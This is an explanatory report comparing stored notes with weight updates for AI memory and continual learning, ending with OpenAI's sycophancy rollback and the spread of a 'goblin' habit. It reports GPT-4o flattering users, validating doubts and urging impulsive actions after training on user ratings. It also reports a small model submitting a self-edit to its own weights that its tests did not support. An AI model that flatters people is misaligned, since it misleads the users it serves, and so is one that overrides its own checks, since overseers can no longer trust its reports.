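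The fading adapter was worst at recalling long-lived facts, which people would most expect it to keep. It recalled only 34% of those that were still valid. Two facts can share a column, and each write resets that column's lifespan, so a note about lunch could make the user's profession fade within weeks. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tried reserving extra columns for long-lived facts. This raised recall to 75%, but it doubled the adapter's size from 11 to 22 MB and reduced the share of outdated long-lived facts that the system recognised as expired from 78% to 27%.

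Speed was less of a problem. The adapter answered a question in 94 milliseconds, compared with 360 for retrieval, because it had no notes to search and read. Writing a fact to the adapter took between 1.8 and 13.1 seconds, depending on the number of gradient steps, while retrieval took 2.4 seconds to store one. Over a user's whole history, the adapter took 14% more time than retrieval.

These users were also simulated, and most of the tests used fixed sentence templates with placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" for the facts. The score was about the same in ordinary English (0.54). But in both versions the system received a ready-made list of facts, whereas a real assistant has to pick them out of conversation.

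### Adapters for style and text for details

An adapter may be better suited to a person's writing style than to facts about them. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) combined the two kinds of memory and tested them on real people's past work. A 4-billion-parameter model had to write scientific abstracts in the style of particular researchers and product reviews in the style of particular Amazon customers, with 100 people in each task.

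The system works through a person's history in five periods. From the second period on, it trains the personal adapter on only 30% of each period's texts. It chooses texts that score as reasonably well formed under the base model but that the adapter predicts poorly compared with the base model. It then checks which texts the updated adapter still predicts badly and keeps up to 50 of them as ordinary text.

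To write something new, the model searches these saved texts for relevant ones. If it finds any, it computes two sets of probabilities for the next word, p_ret with the saved texts in the context window and p_par without them. It then mixes the two:

p = λ · p_ret + (1 − λ) · p_par

Kim and Kim set λ to 0.5, weighting both equally. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the person's own.

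| Method | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Retrieval only | 0.301 | 0.276 |
| Adapter only | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Adapter and retrieval | 0.350 | 0.326 |

Here the adapter did better than retrieval, which made the reviews worse by bringing in texts about unrelated products. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The differences are modest, and word overlap is only a rough measure of similar style, but another language model acting as a judge also preferred the combined system's writing to the unmodified model's.

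When Kim and Kim trained the adapter on all of a person's texts instead of the selected 30%, its score on abstracts dropped to 0.300, no better than with no adapter. The hybrid takes more compute because it runs the model twice for every word to mix the probabilities. It did this for only 41% of review requests, since the rest had no sufficiently relevant text to retrieve.

### Storage for 100 million users

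Each of these experiments involved at most a few hundred people at a time. A large assistant has far more users, so suppose a company wants to store personal weights for 100 million of them. Its model has a trillion weights, each taking one byte, and the company keeps no backups.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reports a median file size of about 168 MB among public adapters for models with 8 billion parameters. By comparison, 10 kB of text per user is enough for about 1,700 words of notes.

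| Stored for each user | Size | Total for 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | 1 TB | 100 exabytes |
| An adapter | 168 MB | About 17 petabytes |
| Li's memory rows, for 100 facts | 88 kB | About 9 terabytes |
| Text notes | 10 kB | 1 terabyte |

An exabyte is a million terabytes. Full copies would fill more than four million 24 TB hard drives, which rules them out. The notes would fit on one drive, and the adapters would need about 700, which a large company could easily afford.

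The figure for adapters is probably too low for a model this large. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1% of its model's size. At that ratio, each adapter here would be 10 GB and the total would be an exabyte. On the other hand, Kliukovkin's median file stores its numbers at twice the precision that a server normally uses, and an adapter needs only a low rank to hold a few dozen facts.

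Replacing the core model would cost more than storing the adapters. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, so a new model would require training 100 million new adapters, whereas text notes carry over unchanged. The Samsung system took about 700 seconds to process one simulated user's history. At that rate, with one processor per user at a time, 10,000 processors would need 81 days, even with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters.

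### Many users in one batch

Even with cheap storage, personal weights would slow down the servers. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor reads the model's weights from memory. With a single user, this reading takes much longer than the calculation, so servers handle many users at once. As *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, the software stacks the inputs x_1 to x_K from K users into one matrix and multiplies it by the weight matrix W in a single operation. If the batch contains 256 requests, the processor reads W once and produces 256 tokens, one for each request.

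This works only because all the users share W. If each had a full personal copy, the processor would have to read 256 different sets of weights to produce the same 256 tokens.

Adapters preserve most of the benefit. For user u, the layer computes

h_u = Wx_u + B_u A_u x_u

The server can still calculate Wx_u for all users together. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how current systems do this and then add each request's adapter term. In theory, the rank-8 adapter described earlier adds only about 0.4% more multiplications.

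In practice it is much larger. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed batches of 256 requests. Raising the number of different adapters in the batch from 8 to 128 increased the time for each step from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on one with 7 billion. The standard software sets aside enough work units for the whole batch every time it runs an adapter. An adapter that serves 10 requests needs one unit but gets 16, and the other 15 start and stop without doing any work.

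*LoRazor* sizes the work to the largest group of requests that share an adapter, which cut the time spent on adapters by about 28% when there were 128 of them. It also stops using an adapter partway through an answer and lets the base model finish. Together, these changes let it handle up to three times as many requests as the standard software, with an average relative accuracy loss of 2.9%. Stopping early did much more harm on some tasks than on others, so an operator has to test it for each adapter, which is feasible for 128 adapters but hard for 100 million.

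Personal adapters also make it harder to reuse computation across users. Many chats begin with the same long instructions from the developer, so a server can process that text once and reuse the intermediate results for everybody. Kliukovkin notes that results computed with one adapter are generally invalid with another, so the server would have to process the same instructions again for each user. Some newer systems share part of this work, but nearly all of them either accept approximate results or need specially trained adapters.

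Storing a user's facts as text also takes up memory during a chat. Notes of 10 kB come to roughly 2,500 tokens, and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the intermediate results for that many tokens occupy about 330 MB of the processor's memory. That is more than a typical adapter for the same model. Retrieval reduces memory use by loading only a few relevant notes, and the server can still use the same weights for every user.

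Serving many adapters at once is already routine on a smaller scale. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters* describes a company that runs hundreds of them across products with millions of customers, but each adapter is for a task or product rather than a person. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 research systems for serving multiple adapters and found that the median main test used 20. Only ten systems were tested with 1,000 or more. In one company's data, five adapters out of more than a thousand received over 70% of requests, so a server could keep the popular ones loaded. With personal adapters, no small group would receive most of the requests, and nearly every request in a batch would need a different adapter.

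Kim and Kim suggest grouping users with similar preferences and giving each group an adapter. With 10,000 groups, the adapters would take up 1.7 terabytes instead of 17 petabytes, and a company could send each group's requests to a server that already had the right adapter loaded. But a group adapter can capture only what its members have in common, such as a preference for short answers, so a fact about one member, such as a peanut allergy, would still have to go in a note.

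## Tests of memory against retraining

Stored notes can give a model facts, such as a user's peanut allergy, but it is less clear that they can make the model better at a job. An assistant that did a company's accounts for a year would need to learn many things that nobody writes down, such as which invoices tend to cause trouble and how the manager likes to hear bad news. Researchers have begun to compare stored text with weight changes on tasks a little closer to this kind of work, mostly with small models and short training runs.

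### The argument that notes are not enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made the best-known case against notes in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He imagines saxophone lessons in which each student gets one try. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads these instructions and has to play straight away. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions get, because a player learns by trying, listening and adjusting.

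Patel accepts that models learn within a session. A model helping to draft an essay may start with poor suggestions and make good ones after seeing a few paragraphs rewritten, but it loses its sense of the writer's taste when the session ends. A written summary can preserve some of it. Patel thinks summaries work best in programming, where most of what matters is already text, but has seen a coding assistant undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

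The argument depends on how much of a job people or models can put into words. It also assumes that changing the weights would work better, but repeated weight changes have a well-known problem.

### Why a network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks use the same weights. A network with three weights is enough to show it. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Task A has the input (1, 1, 0), and the right answer is 2. Task B has the input (0, 1, 1), and the right answer is −1. Both tasks use the second weight.

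All the weights start at 0, and the program trains on task A first, using squared error as the loss. A weight whose input is 0 has no effect on the answer, so its gradient is 0 and it stays at 0. The other two weights, w₁ and w₂, rise together until each is 1 and the answer is 2.

Next, the program trains on task B alone. The network's answer to B is 1, which is 2 too high, so gradient steps lower w₂ and w₃ by the same amount until the answer is right. This makes the answer to A wrong, because it also depends on w₂. Training doesn't correct this error, because the loss now measures only task B.

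| Training | Weights | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| A and B together | (1.67, 0.33, −1.33) | 2 | −1 |
| A, then B with only w₃ free to change | (1, 1, −2) | 2 | −1 |

The network has room for both tasks, as the last two rows show. Developers can get the effect of the fourth row by mixing old examples into the new training data, a method called replay. But the set of old examples grows as the model learns more. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that current models have already gone through several training stages, which makes it hard to choose a mixture that preserves what the model learned in each.

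Lin and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, measured forgetting in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using a batch of paraphrases of a single fact for each gradient step. Then they tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions that were not part of the training. Fine-tuning all the weights lowered the model's score by 89%, while training a LoRA adapter instead lowered it by 71%.

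### Updating only a few memory slots

The approach in the last row of the table avoids the damage by leaving the shared weight unchanged. Lin and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale by replacing one layer of the model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold 1,024 trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up a few slots and combines their contents. A fact about a television programme therefore uses different slots from most other text, though some slots serve general purposes such as grammar.

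To find the slots that are safe to change, the training program gives each slot i a score:

score(i) = (slot i's share of the look-ups in this batch) × log((N + 1)/(n_i + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n_i is the number of those batches in which the model used slot i. If the model used the slot in all 1,000, the logarithm is 0, so the score is 0 however often the model uses the slot for the new fact. If it used the slot in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. The program updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

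With this method, the model learned the new facts at least as well, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%. Some facts needed very few slots. For example, the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, Vienna, needed 25.

The 89% fall on NaturalQuestions was from a low starting score. An ordinary model of the same size scored only about 0.14 out of 1 after training runs that barely changed it. The methods also used different training algorithms, since Lin and colleagues chose the best one for each. With the simpler algorithm that suited the memory layer, full fine-tuning and LoRA both caused less forgetting but also less learning.

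A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to models that other developers have already trained, which would make the method easier to adopt. It too found that the model learned quickly and forgot little with this method, while full fine-tuning taught it little and badly damaged its ability to solve mathematical word problems.

All these tests used facts, and Lin and colleagues call retrieval the natural solution for facts today. They aim for a model that gets better with experience at tasks like coding, where it is hard to know what to retrieve, but they did not test this kind of learning.

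### Eight methods on the same tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a study by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, directly compares changes to text with changes to weights, testing skills as well as facts. It distinguishes cases where the model moves to a new domain, such as from tool use to finance, from cases where the task stays the same but facts about the world change, such as who a country's prime minister is.

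The study tested eight methods, and in most tests all of them started from Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters.

| Approach | Method | What it does between stages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GEPA | Rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best |
| Text | ACE | Adds lessons to a written playbook and drops old ones |
| Fine-tuning on examples | SFT | Trains all the weights on the right answers |
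| Fine-tuning on examples | SDFT | Does the same, but pulls the model towards its own earlier outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | Rewards answers that beat the average of a group of attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | Trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
| Compression | Cartridges | Freezes the model and trains a compact substitute for a long text |
| Compression | In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights while reading an input, then resets them |

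After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every task. The usual measure of forgetting, backward transfer, is the average over earlier tasks of

(score at the end) − (score just after training on that task)

A model that scores 60% on tool use right after training on it and 45% at the end of all training has a backward transfer of −15 points for that task.

In each stage, the four methods that train all the weights made one pass through 500 examples in batches of 32. This came to about 16 gradient steps and took less than an hour on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Lin and colleagues saw severe forgetting over a thousand steps. Training for only 16 steps avoids much of that forgetting, but it also limits what the model can learn.

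### New domains

The first test took the model through tool use, financial questions and biology. GEPA learned fastest. Its score on the financial questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then fell nearly all the way back during the biology stage. ACE showed a similar but smaller rise and fall. SDFT learned more slowly, but it was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting points. SDPO ended above its starting point in finance and biology. The compression methods' scores changed little or fell.

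*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that text alone is not enough in most of its settings, but this test is evidence only against putting every lesson into one document. GEPA never changed the weights, so the model could still do everything it could do before. Its finance score fell because GEPA had overwritten a good set of finance instructions with instructions for biology. If someone had saved the finance version and reloaded it for financial questions, the old score would have come back. A memory store does roughly this when it retrieves the right note for a task, but none of the eight methods was a store of that kind.

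Each task also required its own answer format, and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore have been a failure to format the answer correctly, such as using the wrong brackets, rather than a loss of skill.

### Facts that change

For the second test, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They collected facts that had changed, such as São Paulo's twin cities, and facts that had not, such as where a writer died. A good method should learn the changed facts without altering the unchanged ones.

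GEPA got the best scores on changed facts, 18% in the first period and 24% in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%. Its instructions were chosen by how well they did on validation questions about changed facts, which probably inflates its scores on those facts. SDFT, the steadiest method across domains, did badly here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 30% to 15%. It pulls a model towards its own earlier outputs, which helps to preserve a skill but makes it harder to correct an outdated belief. GRPO did best of the methods that change weights, averaging 1.6 points above the untouched model on changed facts without losing unchanged ones.

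Much of this damage came from the test. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat a list or spell a name differently, so the training data included "new facts" that weren't new. The researchers made a cleaner version with only real changes and gave partial credit for nearly right answers. On that version, SDFT and SDPO no longer lowered scores on the unchanged facts, but SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning didn't teach the model the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set, where the untouched model scored 0.17. These are small gains from a single training run, and it would be hard to do better than a text note containing the new fact.

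### Weak trends and chains of actions

Some lessons are hard to write down because they are spread thinly over many cases. To test this, the study gave the model annual reports that US companies had filed between 2015 and 2020, and asked whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model trained on one year at a time. Before training, it was right about half the time.

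GEPA produced general advice about reading financial reports, which made its predictions for later years worse. GRPO also got worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that the reward often went to bad reasoning. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, but by the end of the series only one later year was left to predict, with 50 test reports. Random guessing would get 31 or more of those (62%) right about 6% of the time. Cartridges, which kept the model's weights frozen, stayed between 55% and 58% throughout. Weight changes should have their clearest advantage on this kind of task, but the evidence for one is thin.

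In the last test, the closest to a real job, an agent had to carry out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step chains with an ACE playbook and 32.4% without one. An 8-billion-parameter model completed none before it was fine-tuned on a stronger agent's successful attempts, and 40% afterwards. The playbook and fine-tuning both helped at every chain length, though success was close to zero for chains of ten steps.

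The two results are hard to compare because the models and the sources of the lessons differed. They do suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the choice between notes and training depends on how much of the work a model can already do. The larger model could do some of it, and notes made it more reliable. The smaller one could not manage even short chains, and training on a better agent's work helped it. The study did not try giving the small model the playbook, so notes might have helped it too.

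### Google's sleep framework

If lessons do have to reach the weights, the system needs a way to add them without overwriting earlier learning. Google Research announced one design in *The sleep framework* (October 2026), and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The model alternates between a wake phase, when it takes in new text, and a sleep phase, when it takes in little or nothing and works on what it has already learned.

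The model has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. Fast blocks pick up new information quickly and soon lose it, while slow blocks keep it for longer. In one example, a fast block updates ten times for every update of the next one. Before each of these updates, the system moves what the fast block has learned into the slower block:

1. It calculates the fast block's next weights but does not apply them yet.
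2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block, built from two narrow tables like a LoRA adapter.
3. It trains only these new weights, until the model with the updated fast block gives much the same outputs as the model did before.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights out of the fast block, which can then learn something else.

In the three-weight network, this is like adding a fourth weight for task B instead of changing the one that task A needs. The drawback is that the model keeps growing. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building in the extra weights from the start and switching them on as needed, which leaves large but limited room for new learning.

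In the second half of sleep, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few at random. It trains a separate copy of the model on each text and gives a reward of 1 if the copy does better at a test task and 0 if it doesn't. Over time, the model learns to write more useful practice texts. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the word "dreaming", but for a process that only rewrites notes.

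Behrouz and colleagues tested the first half of sleep alone on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters that had to learn new categories of text in stages. On all three datasets, this method was more accurate than in-context learning and an older method that discourages changes to important weights. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, says the model forgot almost nothing as it learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another.

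The models in these tests learned from standard datasets rather than from users. A company that applied the method to conversations would have to choose between one set of weights shared by everyone and a separate set for each person, which would carry the serving costs of personal adapters.

### A model that edits its own weights

A model's weights can change without gradient steps. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model write new values into its own weights by reasoning about what was wrong. The software blocked gradients and training of any kind.

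The model was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. At the start of each session, it received its graded answers to a set of mathematics problems. It could then run code to read or change its weights, look at its internal states, and answer practice problems with and without an edit. Each session allowed 20 such runs of the model and 200 runs of code.

In one session, the model saw that about 80% of its answers had hit the length limit, but that 96% of the finished ones were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It compared its internal states for finished and unfinished answers and found the direction u in which they differed. Several edits to late layers made things worse, so it tried layer 8, where it changed two tables of weights according to

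W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This removes 5% of what each table contributes in that direction. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on problems the model could not see, and the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%. Its only change was to add 0.5 to a setting that controls timing in many of the layers.

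Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, could no longer solve any of its practice problems, and withdrew. The 9-billion-parameter model also added noise but submitted the result, even though its own tests had not supported the edit. Its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-parameter model improved largely because more of its answers finished before the limit. On one problem, the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The edit corrected a fault in the model's behavior without adding knowledge, and nothing in the sessions came from users. Each session also started again from the original weights, so Fan and colleagues have not yet shown that improvements can build on one another. Still, a model that can find and fix its own fault within a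 few hours on one processor can change its weights with much less time and computing than a training run needs. Such changes are also easier to get wrong, as the 9-billion-parameter model shows.

### Whether better notes would be enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, responds to arguments like Patel's by suggesting that models may not need to change their weights on the job. When a model finishes a task, it can write short notes to keep permanently in its context window and longer documentation to look up when needed. Coding assistants already work this way. The essay attributes their failures to the models, which are not yet good at judging what a fresh copy of themselves would need to know.

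The essay proposes training this skill with a reinforcement learning task in which a model does some work and writes notes, and a fresh copy then uses the notes on other tasks. The reward would depend on how well the copy does, minus a penalty for long notes. Most of the copy's tasks would resemble the original one, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note. That would help with mistakes like ChatGPT adding a Half Moon Bay sign to a picture of a dog.

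Space is less of a constraint than it seems. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half takes 50 days to fill. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that half takes more than a year to fill. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

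The essay concedes that gains in intelligence must wait for the next release, and the proposed training task is only a sketch. It also points out that the disagreement shrinks as releases become more frequent. If a developer released a new model every hour, trained on the lessons of the past hour, notes plus retraining would amount to continual learning in the weights. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has already cut the interval between releases to about five hours for one of its models.

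There is some evidence that models are getting better at taking notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes agents that keep their notes in files and revise them between sessions. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that several versions of Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* with this kind of memory. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything, filled 413 files in 10,000 steps, and won one of the game's badges. The newer Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. In one run, Claude recorded the wrong position for a building and kept falling into the same trap until the notes were checked against the original log and corrected.

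A newer model would probably play better even without notes, so these results don't isolate the value of memory, but they do show how much that value depends on the weights. All the versions could write files, but the later ones had learned in training what was worth writing. In Patel's analogy, the next student still starts with only a page of instructions, but is a much better musician than the last one and has better instructions.

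Retrieving the right entry from memory remains a problem. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored a rule for every puzzle it was likely to meet again. The software picked six entries from memory before it saw each puzzle, and these included the right rule only 40 times out of 154. Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, because an agent can do well for a long time without learning anything.

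In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress came largely with new models, so it is better evidence for frequent retraining than for notes. It also weakens the 2025 argument in practice, because an assistant's inability to learn on the job matters less if a much more capable assistant replaces it every few months.

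### Combining the two

Dorovatas and colleagues, in a paper that came out of an October 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, propose using both memory and retraining. They argue that a store of separate notes eventually grows without limit or loses important details when the system compresses it, and that a frozen model can't adapt when its users' needs change fundamentally. Frequent weight updates, however, bring back catastrophic forgetting.

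In this design, the system writes to a long-term memory while it is in use, without changing its weights. Periodically, once it has gathered enough experience, it stops interacting with the outside world and reviews its memories. It trains the core model on whatever is generally useful in them, then deletes the memories it no longer needs. For example, the fact that one user is vegetarian would stay in long-term memory. But if many users had corrected recipes that ignored their diets, the core model could learn to check for dietary restrictions before suggesting a meal.

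This is a framework rather than a working system, and the experiments only partly support it. They suggest that changing facts are better stored as text, and that a model's weights determine how well it can use that text. They have not shown how to extract general lessons from a store of personal notes. Dorovatas and colleagues also leave open whether people should set the rules for when the system consolidates its memories or the model should learn when to do so. In controlled training, the developer makes that decision.

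## Two OpenAI training updates that changed behaviour for everyone

A developer that controls what goes into the shared weights can still choose badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Later that year its models began to mention goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI traced to the training of one optional personality. In both cases, training put behaviour that pleased some users or suited one setting into weights that everyone shared.

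### The update that flattered

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT's default personality, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it praised people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in use for about five days.

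Each GPT-4o update combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had first tested separately. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

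Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the training program scores each answer by

R = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_thumbs

where w is the weight on user ratings. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from the ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer leads by 0.3 − 0.8w, so training favours it as long as w is below 0.375. Now suppose that three adjustments each shift 0.15 of the weight towards pleasing the user. Any one of them leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06.

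OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and changes to memory or training data wouldn't act only through w. Still, the example fits the company's early assessment that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have changed the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user told that her business plan is brilliant can click thumbs-up long before she finds out whether the plan works. Her click also helps change other users' answers, which a note in her memory saying that she likes encouragement would not do. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI conceded that a single default could not suit all of them.

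Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly. This is possibly because memory gives a model personal details to use in flattery, while the weights determine how likely it is to flatter. If so, deleting every saved note would have made the flattery less personal, but probably wouldn't have reduced it much.

### What the tests and the testers found

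OpenAI's fixed test sets gave generally good results, including on behaviour. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that agreed too much with well-meaning users could pass.

The trial with a small group of users also looked good, but it was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A high score was therefore weak evidence that the answers had improved.

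The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model and thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the good numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial gives some reason to doubt that a minority's taste spread to everyone. If the people in it liked the new model, the flattery may have appealed to most users, at least at first. The conflict would then be between what a user enjoys reading now and what helps them later, and giving each user a separate assistant would not resolve it.

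After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when testers' impressions were the only evidence and the user trial looked good. It added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and planned an optional early phase in which interested users could try some models and report problems. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

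In the first account, OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. This should have reduced the pressure to find one style for everybody. One of the personalities ChatGPT later offered was Nerdy.

### Where the goblins came from

People who chose the Nerdy style got a system prompt telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The setting applied only to the user who chose it, but OpenAI had trained the shared model to follow such prompts, using a reward signal for answers that fitted the style.

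OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

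The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the word occurred. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so responses with Nerdy averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without it.

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The company had meant to encourage playful language and had not noticed that the reward favoured creature metaphors.

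That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but not those elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only to answers with the prompt.

Reusing the model's own answers probably strengthened the habit:

1. The Nerdy reward favours playful answers, and some of these mention goblins.
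2. The model starts to mention goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning on these examples makes goblins more likely still, including in the next round of answers.

If an answer that mentions goblins is reused in training without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention them in ordinary answers too. The loop can also carry a habit from one model to the next. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

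OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered training examples that contained the creature words. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

OpenAI employees noticed the problem while testing Codex, and the company added an instruction to the text that the model receives before each task. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

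### Why a reward does not stay where it applies

The Nerdy prompt is text in the context window, and the model computes its answers from the same weights whether or not that text is there. A model with only two weights shows what follows. Let the chance that an answer mentions a goblin be

1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₀ + w₁n

Here n is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. At the start, w₀ is −6 and w₁ is 0, so the chance is about 0.25% in both cases.

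Training now rewards goblins, but only in Nerdy answers. When n is 1, both weights affect s equally, so each gradient step raises them by the same amount. After each has risen by 2, the chance of a goblin is about 12% with the prompt. Without the prompt it is 1.8%, roughly seven times what it was, although the training used no ordinary answers. Raising w₁ alone could have produced the same 12%, but the reward did not favour leaving w₀ unchanged.

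The same overlap causes catastrophic forgetting, but here it spreads a new habit instead of erasing an old skill. OpenAI observed that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the overlap was large. When the chances are small, a rise in w₀ multiplies both by about the same factor, while a rise in w₁ increases only the Nerdy one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) by training small open models to mention goblins. They fine-tuned adapters on thousands of answers that all contained the word, with one system prompt per adapter, and then tested them with other prompts. They repeated the experiment with 15 training prompts, four habits and two models.

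The training prompt affected how far the goblins spread. In the table below, the first two rows come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last two are averages over three personas.

| Training | Goblins with the training prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing default answers | 64.0% | 6.1% |
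| A distinct persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt first, then a distinct persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences the model's answers under every prompt. Changes to this persona therefore spread widely, while training under a very different persona mostly changes that persona. Across the experiments, habits spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from the default.

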